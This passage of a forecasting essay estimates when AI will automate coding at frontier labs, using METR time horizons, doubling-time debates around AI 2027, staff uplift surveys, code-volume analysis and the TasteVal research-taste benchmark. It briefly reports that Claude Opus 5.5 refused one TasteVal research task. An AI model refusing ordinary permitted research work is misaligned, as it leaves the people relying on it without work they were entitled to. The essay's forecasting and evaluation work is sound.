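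The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the horizon, so even large errors in the horizon move it only modestly. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and at a four-month doubling time that whole range shifts the date by 11 months. Errors in the doubling time have a larger effect. Using the old seven-month figure instead of four months delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by 32 months.

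The projected date also depends on the success rate required. If an automated coder needed a one-year horizon at only a 50% success rate, GPT-6 Astra would be 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the projected date would be May 2028.

Nobody has measured what horizon a lab would need, and forecasters disagree widely about it. For the *AI 2027* forecast of the superhuman coder, Jurkovic chose a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Their central values are 6.3 doublings apart, which would take about two years at four months per doubling.

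The ten-year requirement is longer than any single coding task a lab engineer does because it applies to METR's tasks, which are tidier than a lab's real work, and uses METR's human times, which come from people who are new to the task. The forecast put the requirement at only six months for real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives. Lifland multiplied that by about 20 to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and the job.

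### Will the doubling time keep shrinking?

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028. That is more than a year earlier than the date in the table for his one-year requirement and four-month doubling time. Forecasters get earlier dates when they expect each doubling to take less time than the last, either because longer tasks demand few new skills or because AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

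*AI 2027*'s forecast contains a simple version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon, this trend reaches one working year after 27 months, in May 2028, and three working years two months later. If each doubling took 10% *longer* than the last instead, even the one-year requirement would not be met until January 2032. Lifland gave a 45% chance to shrinking doubling times, 45% to constant ones and 10% to lengthening ones.

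The forecast's first main reason for expecting the doubling time to shrink was that METR's data already showed task lengths growing faster since 2024. The second was that going from a one-month project to a two-month project seems to require few extra skills, whereas going from one day to two requires more.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this curve in 2025. The total time for n doublings is

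T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

which never exceeds 10T, however large n is. *AI 2027*'s forecast started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on the shrinking curve AI would reach *every* horizon, including a trillion years, within 45 months. Where AI starts from hardly matters either. Titotal cited a Reddit user who changed the starting horizon in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

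Titotal also objected that the forecasters had assumed each doubling time would be 10% shorter than the last without justifying that figure or allowing for uncertainty, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. The speedup since 2024 could just as well be a one-time shift to a faster exponential trend, or a temporary boost from training models to act as agents.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some of it but disagreed with titotal about method. He agreed to drop one argument, about labs releasing models sooner after training them, and his revised model allows for uncertainty in the rate of shrinkage. Feedback on the original forecast had already led him to move his median for this method from 2027 to 2029. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note that their work relied substantially on intuitive judgment. They also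 disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. The bug had shifted a median by about nine months.

They also defended the curve's strangest feature. A superhuman AI could do tasks of any length at least as well as people, so it would have no finite horizon. With a constant doubling time, the horizon always stays finite, so if such an AI will ever exist, the doubling time has to shrink at some point. This argument seems right, but it gives no reason to think that the doubling time has started to shrink, or that 10% is the right rate.

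The measurements so far weakly favor a constant doubling time. METR found that an exponential fit the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential line showed four hours by the end of the year.

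A later check gives a similar result. *AI 2027*'s forecast started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025. By September 2026, that grows to 4 hours if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, or 7.2 hours if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The estimate above for GPT-6 Astra is 3.9 hours, but it relies on a borrowed ratio and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so it fits both predictions. The two curves don't separate clearly until 2027.

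The doubling time has not clearly kept falling. For models since 2024, it was 89 days (just under three months) in METR's January revision and 3.6 months in November's figures. The task sets differ, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown. The trend looks more like a switch from one exponential to another, as titotal describes. *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as growth of threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

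### Tidy tasks and a lab's own work

The forecasting company FutureSearch, which also worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, gave a median date of 2033 for the superhuman coder, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained that the company mostly agreed with them about how fast AI was improving on benchmarks, but disagreed about how large the gap is between scoring well on benchmarks and working as a coder inside a lab.

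FutureSearch started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, which take a person about eight hours. The *AI 2027* forecasters' extrapolation put this in 2026. FutureSearch then added time for everything that RE-Bench leaves out:

| What AI still has to learn | FutureSearch | AI 2027 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes in very large codebases | 11 months | 3 months |
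| Working without supplied tests or clear instructions | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |

These differences add up to more than three years. About seven months of that comes from the superhuman coder's extreme speed and low cost, most of which an automated coder would not need. The largest part comes from feedback, the signals AI learns to code from, such as whether its program passes a test. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, it is hard to imagine a lab producing and checking good examples of such work in much less time.

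Results from 2026 support FutureSearch's view of which step is hard, though AI has handled large projects better than FutureSearch's estimates would suggest. In March, Greenblatt of Redwood Research looked at software tasks that need no new ideas and that AI can check easily and cheaply. He estimated that the 50% horizon on these was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, which put it somewhere between a month and several years. He had expected it to be only four times as long.

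An agent can keep testing and fixing such work, so a bad early decision rarely ruins it. Greenblatt had agents work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labor. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* cites a test by Epoch AI in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. Greenblatt thought progress on these tasks was already clearly faster than exponential, since an agent that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can keep working however long the task is.

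He estimated that the horizon for tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work was two or three times shorter than METR's. If so, the correction is only one or two doublings, or four to six months.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eight months later, suggest a much bigger gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, so if OpenAI's agents ran on a similar model, the horizon inside the company was 13 to 20 times shorter.

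Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the comparison at 80% success and found an even larger gap. For the same models, the horizon he estimated on METR's scale was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He inferred the METR values from the models' scores on a broader capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. He also lists the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible, which could matter a good deal at 80%. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

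A 33-fold gap equals five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Simply adding 20 months to the dates in the table would be a mistake, because it could count the gap twice. Lifland's ten-year requirement was already 20 times his requirement for real work because he expected a gap of this kind between tidy and untidy tasks. It is less clear how much allowance Kokotajlo's one-year requirement contains.

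Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His figures imply that it stood at about 12 minutes at the start of September. From there, it would reach a working year in September 2030 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2034 if it doubled every seven months. Greenblatt had seen no sign in March that the gap was growing quickly, and four months of data from one company is very little evidence. But if the slower growth continues, METR's trend will give dates that are years too early, even for forecasters who made a generous allowance at the start.

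### Does any finite horizon mean that AI can do all the coding?

An AI with a finite horizon could qualify as an automated coder. The test compares AI alone with human coders who have no AI, so the AI can fail at some tasks and make up for it by doing the others much faster. A lab can also divide a year-long project into week-long pieces, as it does now with its engineers. If the agents were good at dividing the work and combining the pieces, a horizon well short of a year might be enough, provided it held for the lab's own code and not only for METR's tasks.

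It is much harder to say what horizon would let the lab carry on as before without its coders. At an 80% horizon of one year, the AI would still fail a fifth of year-long tasks, and GPT-5's results suggest that it would fail many of those on every attempt. Today a person takes over when the agents get stuck. With no coders left, a problem the agents always fail to solve, such as a fault that appears only when a training run uses all of the lab's chips, would stay unsolved however many times they tried.

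The forecast date depends heavily on the required success rate, which forecasters have to pick by judgment. METR does not report time horizons at 99% success, because it would need many more tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. Putting 99% into its formula for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, a figure too uncertain to take literally. At four months per doubling, a model would reach a horizon of one working year at 99% in April 2032, 31 months later than at 80%.

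Even a perfect score would cover only work that METR can turn into a task, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when programs check it. Coders at a lab also have to notice when a request makes no sense, or when code that passes every test will be impossible to maintain. An AI could have an unlimited horizon on METR's tasks and still be bad at this. A lab that wanted to manage without human coders would learn more from measuring the share of its own coding tasks that its agents fail however often they try.

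## What do measured speedups say about the same date?

Forecasters can also estimate when the automated coder (AC) will arrive from how much AI already speeds up the engineers who use it. The AI Futures Project came to prefer this approach in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons for relying less on time horizons: uncertainty about what horizon an AC would need, and disagreement over whether the doubling time will shrink. Both problems are smaller for *coding uplift*, which measures only how much AI speeds up coding at a leading lab.

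Uplift is harder to measure than a model's time horizon. METR can test a time horizon without knowing anything about the lab that built the model. Measuring uplift requires knowing how fast the same engineers would have worked without AI, and by 2026 many developers were unwilling to work without it.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The *AI Futures Model* has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the AC milestone. In the second, it acquires research taste. In the third, automated researchers build better automated researchers, so progress is self-reinforcing. The stages overlap because AI that does only part of the coding already speeds up the work a little.

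At each step, the model uses coding labor, research taste and compute for experiments to calculate how fast the lab's algorithms improve. As effective compute rises, the AI supplies more coding labor and better taste. In August the group added a delay, since a lab has to train a new AI before it benefits from a better algorithm. The delay makes the very fastest scenarios less likely. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as the technology allows, with no government or company slowing it.

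The model's date for the AC depends on how capable AI must be to do the full range of coding tasks. The forecasters estimate that level in three ways. The first is to extrapolate time horizons to the length they think an AC needs, and the second is to extrapolate revenue to the amount they think a company with an AC would earn. The third is to enter today's uplift and its growth rate, from which the model calculates the level. Each forecaster weights and combines the three results, and they gave uplift the most weight.

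### From a speedup to a date

The August update also contains a simpler formula that gives similar dates. It extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If T is the time in which uplift minus one doubles, then

months to AC = T × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the AC's arrival in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

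Other inputs are easy to defend. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound on today's uplift, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in April. The staff's answers suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The full model's median uplift at AC is 32.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
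| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the AC by less than four months, whereas the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland chose for the superhuman coder in *AI 2027* were about two years apart at a four-month doubling time. The uplift method therefore reduces the disagreement about the capability threshold.

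Uncertainty about the starting point matters much more, especially when uplift is close to 1. Uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 would feel almost the same to an engineer, but they are 2.3 doublings apart, or nearly a year at Kokotajlo's rate.

His overall median forecast for the AC was November 2027, six months before the formula's date, partly because the doubling time in the full model shrinks as AI gets closer to doing all the coding. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes in the group's model and for a possible shortage of good training data at the labs.

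### Does a twentyfold speedup mean that AI can work alone?

One reader of the August update asked the AI Futures Project how a speedup could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers. An AI that can't work without programmers would produce nothing once they were gone, however much it had sped up their work.

The objection is a good one. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The engineers would then finish 20 times as much as before, which matches Kokotajlo's threshold. But if every project needs some of that 5%, the AI could not finish any project alone.

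The definition of an AC doesn't require a twentyfold speedup either. An AI would qualify if it could do every coding task and, working alone, exactly match the output of the lab's coders working without AI. If the coders and the AI then worked on separate projects, together they would produce only twice as much as the coders alone.

The model connects the two by assuming that AI becomes extremely fast at most coding tasks before it can do the hardest ones at all, so uplift is already high when AI learns to do the last ones. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so it passes 100% at a definite level of capability. The forecasters chose this curve because they found it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. That seems right, but it gives little indication of when AI will catch up. If the last 1%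 of tasks is unusually hard, uplift could go far beyond 20 while the lab still needs a few of its engineers. Unlike the simple formula, the full model has a setting for how long this tail of difficult tasks is.

### Revenue

The revenue method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. The forecasters compare the leading AI developer's annualized revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, about what the best models gain in a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an AC.

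Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it is a very indirect measure of whether AI can replace a lab's coders. It also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. The forecasters doubted that tenfold growth would last, so they assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year. The level of revenue at which an AC would arrive is also a guess. If that guess is ten times too low, the AC would arrive a year later than forecast if revenue grows tenfold a year, or 17 months later if it grows fivefold.

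Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because he chose the uncertain inputs for each method himself and all three feed into the same model of how fast AI improves. The group tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed its existing views. Lifland did look at the simple formula's output before he settled on his uplift figures.

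### Trials with and without AI

Randomized trials should be the best source for how much AI speeds up work today, because they compare the same kind of work with and without AI. METR ran its first such trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

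The slowdown probably no longer applies, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them. Better AI doesn't make people better at guessing how long a task would have taken without it, and they may get worse if they rarely work without AI any more.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task times by 18% (an uplift of about 1.2) for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by 4% (an uplift of 1.04) for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

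METR considers these numbers a poor guide to the true effect, which is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided entering tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the data left out these tenfold speedups. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another also found it hard to say how long either had taken.

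*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data to test how much the choice of tasks and developers might matter. Even with inputs deliberately chosen to favor high speedups, the estimated speedup is only about 20%. But the data cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit. Neither trial included engineers at frontier labs, who get stronger models before the public does and have reorganized their work around them.

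METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings from real work, using 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. METR's researcher treated this as a soft upper bound and thought the real productivity gain was substantially lower.

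### What Anthropic's staff report

The rapid growth in the uplift forecast comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. In September 2025, the median respondent reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, the average reported uplift with Claude Mythos Preview was 4. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months.

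Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought this overstated the trend, because Mythos Preview was more capable than Anthropic's long-run rate of improvement predicted for that date. They instead used the later date at which the trend would have reached that level, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

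The two survey results don't make a very good trend line, because the first is the median for staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is the geometric mean from a poll of about 130 people on the company's Slack. In another early survey, Anthropic employees reported a 50% productivity boost, or an uplift of 1.5. Starting from 1.5 instead of 1.25 removes one doubling.

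The forecasters argued that exaggeration by staff would not affect the growth rate much unless it was growing. This is true if people overstate uplift *minus one* by the same factor each time. But if they overstate uplift itself by 20% each time, the real figures are 1.04 and 3.3, and the number of doublings rises from 3.6 to 5.8, so a steady bias could make the trend look slower than it is.

Greenblatt doubted the figure of 4. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explained that, taken literally, it means Anthropic would be just as productive without its AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In April he guessed that the true figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone. If he had believed the 4, his median for the AC would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. He was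 unhappy that there was almost no public information about what Anthropic had asked or how long people had thought about it, given how important the number was.

Honest reports of time saved can overstate how much AI helps, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the time saved implies an uplift of 3.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), though the website may be worth very little.

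METR therefore asked 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

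Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. The first two figures imply that uplift minus one doubles about every seven months. With a required uplift of 20, the formula then puts the AC in August 2028. The respondents' own forecast implies a doubling about every 20 months and a date in 2033. Few of these people work at frontier labs and the survey covered more than coding, so neither date is a serious forecast for a lab. But they show how much of the expected speed comes from two surveys at one company.

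METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been reporting speed rather than value, which would make their answers too high. It has also criticized an Anthropic survey whose wording could have made answers too low. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most skeptical answer they could choose was that this was unlikely (below 50%). Anthropic told them at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and one table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

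METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording and questions about value. It also suggests asking managers, who may judge a team's output better than people reporting their own speed. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported uplift again, this time to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They got mid-2028 and warned that the reports might be too optimistic.

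### What eight times as much code implies

Lines of code are easier to count than hours saved. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, concluded from this that AI had probably more than doubled what researchers get done, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

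His simplest model is

research output ∝ (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Other work includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The exponents reflect an estimate that researchers spent about half their time coding before they had AI. If researchers produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa found that the estimated increase in researchers' overall output hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers whose coding speeds up will spend less time on code and more on thinking, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. In one such case, AI makes coding 23 times as fast, and researchers get 2.7 times as much done.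 If code is instead a good substitute for other work, they put most of their time into coding, so a coding speedup of less than fivefold is enough to explain the eightfold rise, and they get 2.9 times as much done.

These estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as an earlier one, but AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting by the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4 and the gain for researchers to about 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues thought it plausible that AI code was 1.5 times as long and that half of it was nearly worthless, which would reduce the researchers' gain to about 1.6.

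Kwa argued that wordier code cannot explain most of the rise in Anthropic's code per person from 2.5 to 8 times its old level. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when the figure was 2.5, and newer models are not much wordier. He had less of an answer to the worry about worthless code, and conceded that people may write more code than is useful because it has become fun. His central estimate was that coding agents alone increase how much researchers get done by a factor of about 2.5. The lab's overall pace also depends on compute, so METR assessed it separately in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

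The AC date implied by Kwa's argument depends on the value of the extra code. In his simplest model, eight times as much code means coding is eight times as fast. With a coding uplift of 8 and Kokotajlo's other figures, the formula gives a date of March 2027. If only a third of the new code is worth counting, as his colleague's figures imply, the uplift is 2.7 and the date is early 2028.

Some evidence suggests that much of the extra code doesn't turn into finished work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents led to more code but no more shipped software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic staff produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but that human attention had become the bottleneck. By August, interactive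 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

The time people spend checking agents' code therefore partly limits uplift today. An AC wouldn't need that time, since it has to match a lab's coders without human coders reviewing its work. If the agents' code is good enough to be merged without review, AI could be closer to an AC than the measured speedups suggest. But if reviewers still catch errors that the agents would have missed, the time spent on review is a sign that the lab needs those reviewers.

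## Can AI choose and interpret experiments as well as a lab's researchers?

A lab that had automated its coding would still need someone to choose its experiments. Once agents write code almost instantly, the number of experiments a lab can run depends mainly on its chips, so faster coding adds little. Better research taste would still produce more progress from the same chips.

The AI Futures Model expresses this as a product:

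research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labor and on compute for experiments, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. The forecasters were very unsure how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research, with a 90% interval from 2-fold to about 200-fold. At the low end, replacing every engineer with infinitely fast AI would only double a lab's pace, and any further gain would have to come from better research taste or more compute.

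### From a median researcher to the best

In the model, a researcher's taste is how much progress they get from each experiment, compared with the lab's median researcher. In August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project both estimated that a top researcher gets four times as much as the median. Halstead estimated 4.35 times.

Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments a month, and a median researcher who picks them finds 10 useful improvements. A top researcher would find 40 with the same compute. For the median researcher to find 40, the lab would need more than eight times as much compute, because extra compute has diminishing returns under the model's default settings.

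AI moves up this scale as its general capabilities improve. Under Kokotajlo's estimates, its taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the current pace of 15 points a year, the two doublings from the median to the top would take about 13 months, or about 17 at Lifland's slower rate. When the AI Futures Project first estimated this rate in 2025, it had to rely on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

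The model assumes that a lab replaces each researcher as soon as AI has better taste, and it averages the taste of everyone left, including the AI. Averaging probably undervalues the best researchers, who set directions for many other people. The model also omits any benefit from people and AI catching each other's mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how much a lab would lose by dismissing researchers whose taste AI had only just matched.

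### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures part of this skill with eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, and the three forecasters helped design the benchmark.

The tasks are secret so that future models can't train on them, but the paper includes an example that was left out of the final set. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the Chinese,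 how often to repeat the Zulu, and which of these questions is worth testing with a training run.

The AI under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, ran the experiment and reported the results without interpreting them. Human experts directed the same agent. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and run one experiment at a time.

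The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which divides the computing time the best expert needed to reach their final score by the time the AI needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the AI took 20, the multiplier is 2. If the AI finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the AI's final score instead. If the AI took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores regardless of how long they took, on a scale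 where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's result gets 1.

### What the test found

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
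| Best human attempt on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts. The uncertainty interval for this estimate is wide because there were only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the estimate. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so those models may be no more efficient than the best experts.

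The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because the human standard is the best of about three attempts per task, while a model's figure is the average of its six attempts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, and a lab could spend some of that difference on having the model think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, although the uncertainty interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

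The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). When Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method in many ways, the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

Final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, less than a year apart, the multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by about 60%.

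Both trends can be real if scores level off late in an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small gains, a slightly better score can account for half the multiplier. The two doubling times also use different units, so the slower one doesn't contradict the faster one. But a frontier lab wants improvements that nobody has found yet, rather than an expert's result in less time, so the modest gain in final scores seems at least as relevant as the multiplier.

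### Where AI's judgment failed

The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom dropped an idea partway through, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Mistaking chance for progress does limited harm in a 40-hour exercise, but at a lab it could put a useless change into a training run that costs millions of dollars.

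Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job, including the coding. It was about as efficient as before (0.80 against 0.84), so separating taste from coding does not seem to have made it less efficient. Working alone, it did roughly three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random fluctuations in the score.

In another test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each one's description and the earlier results. A researcher who could do this perfectly would hardly need to run experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score will match the previous one and the best accuracy that randomness allows. If the current trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap in October 2030. This is slow compared with a three-month doubling time.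 Perhaps AI has become much better at learning from experiments than at predicting their results.

None of the AI solutions contained a truly new component. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5.0 to classify 540 of them, along with about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Nearly all followed existing recipes, combined published methods or modified one. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. Doing well on these tasks evidently didn't require new ideas, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI or people would come up with them.

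### How much of this applies to a lab's own research?

Every TasteVal task has a clear score that researchers can check quickly throughout the attempt, but research at a frontier lab seldom has one. To measure the effect of this difference, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version and would presumably have done worse on it too, so AI's performance relative to theirs may not have fallen.

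The experiments were also tiny by a lab's standards. Tasks that fit on one chip can't test how well AI judges from small experiments whether a change will still help in a run with thousands of times as much compute. A lab's researchers have to make that judgment because some changes that improve small models do nothing for large ones.

It is also unclear how the experts would rank inside a frontier lab. If their best attempts were as good as a median researcher's there, a multiplier of 2.3 would put Opus 5.5 more than halfway to a top researcher's 4, measured in doublings. If their best attempts were as good as a top researcher's, Opus 5.5 has surpassed a top researcher. In November, Lifland and colleagues used taste to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and their estimate of AI's taste was lower. In the simulations that fit METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating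 Anthropic's progress, AI typically had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

As with time horizons, these uncertainties matter less than the trend, because a multiplier that is twice too high shifts a date by only three months. The hopeful reading therefore requires AI to be improving at a lab's real decisions about as fast as it improves on TasteVal's eight tasks, even if those tasks don't closely resemble a lab's work. AI could even be improving faster at the real decisions, because labs run many experiments at once, and Jaffe and Sherburn think AI's advantage probably grows more quickly in that setting.

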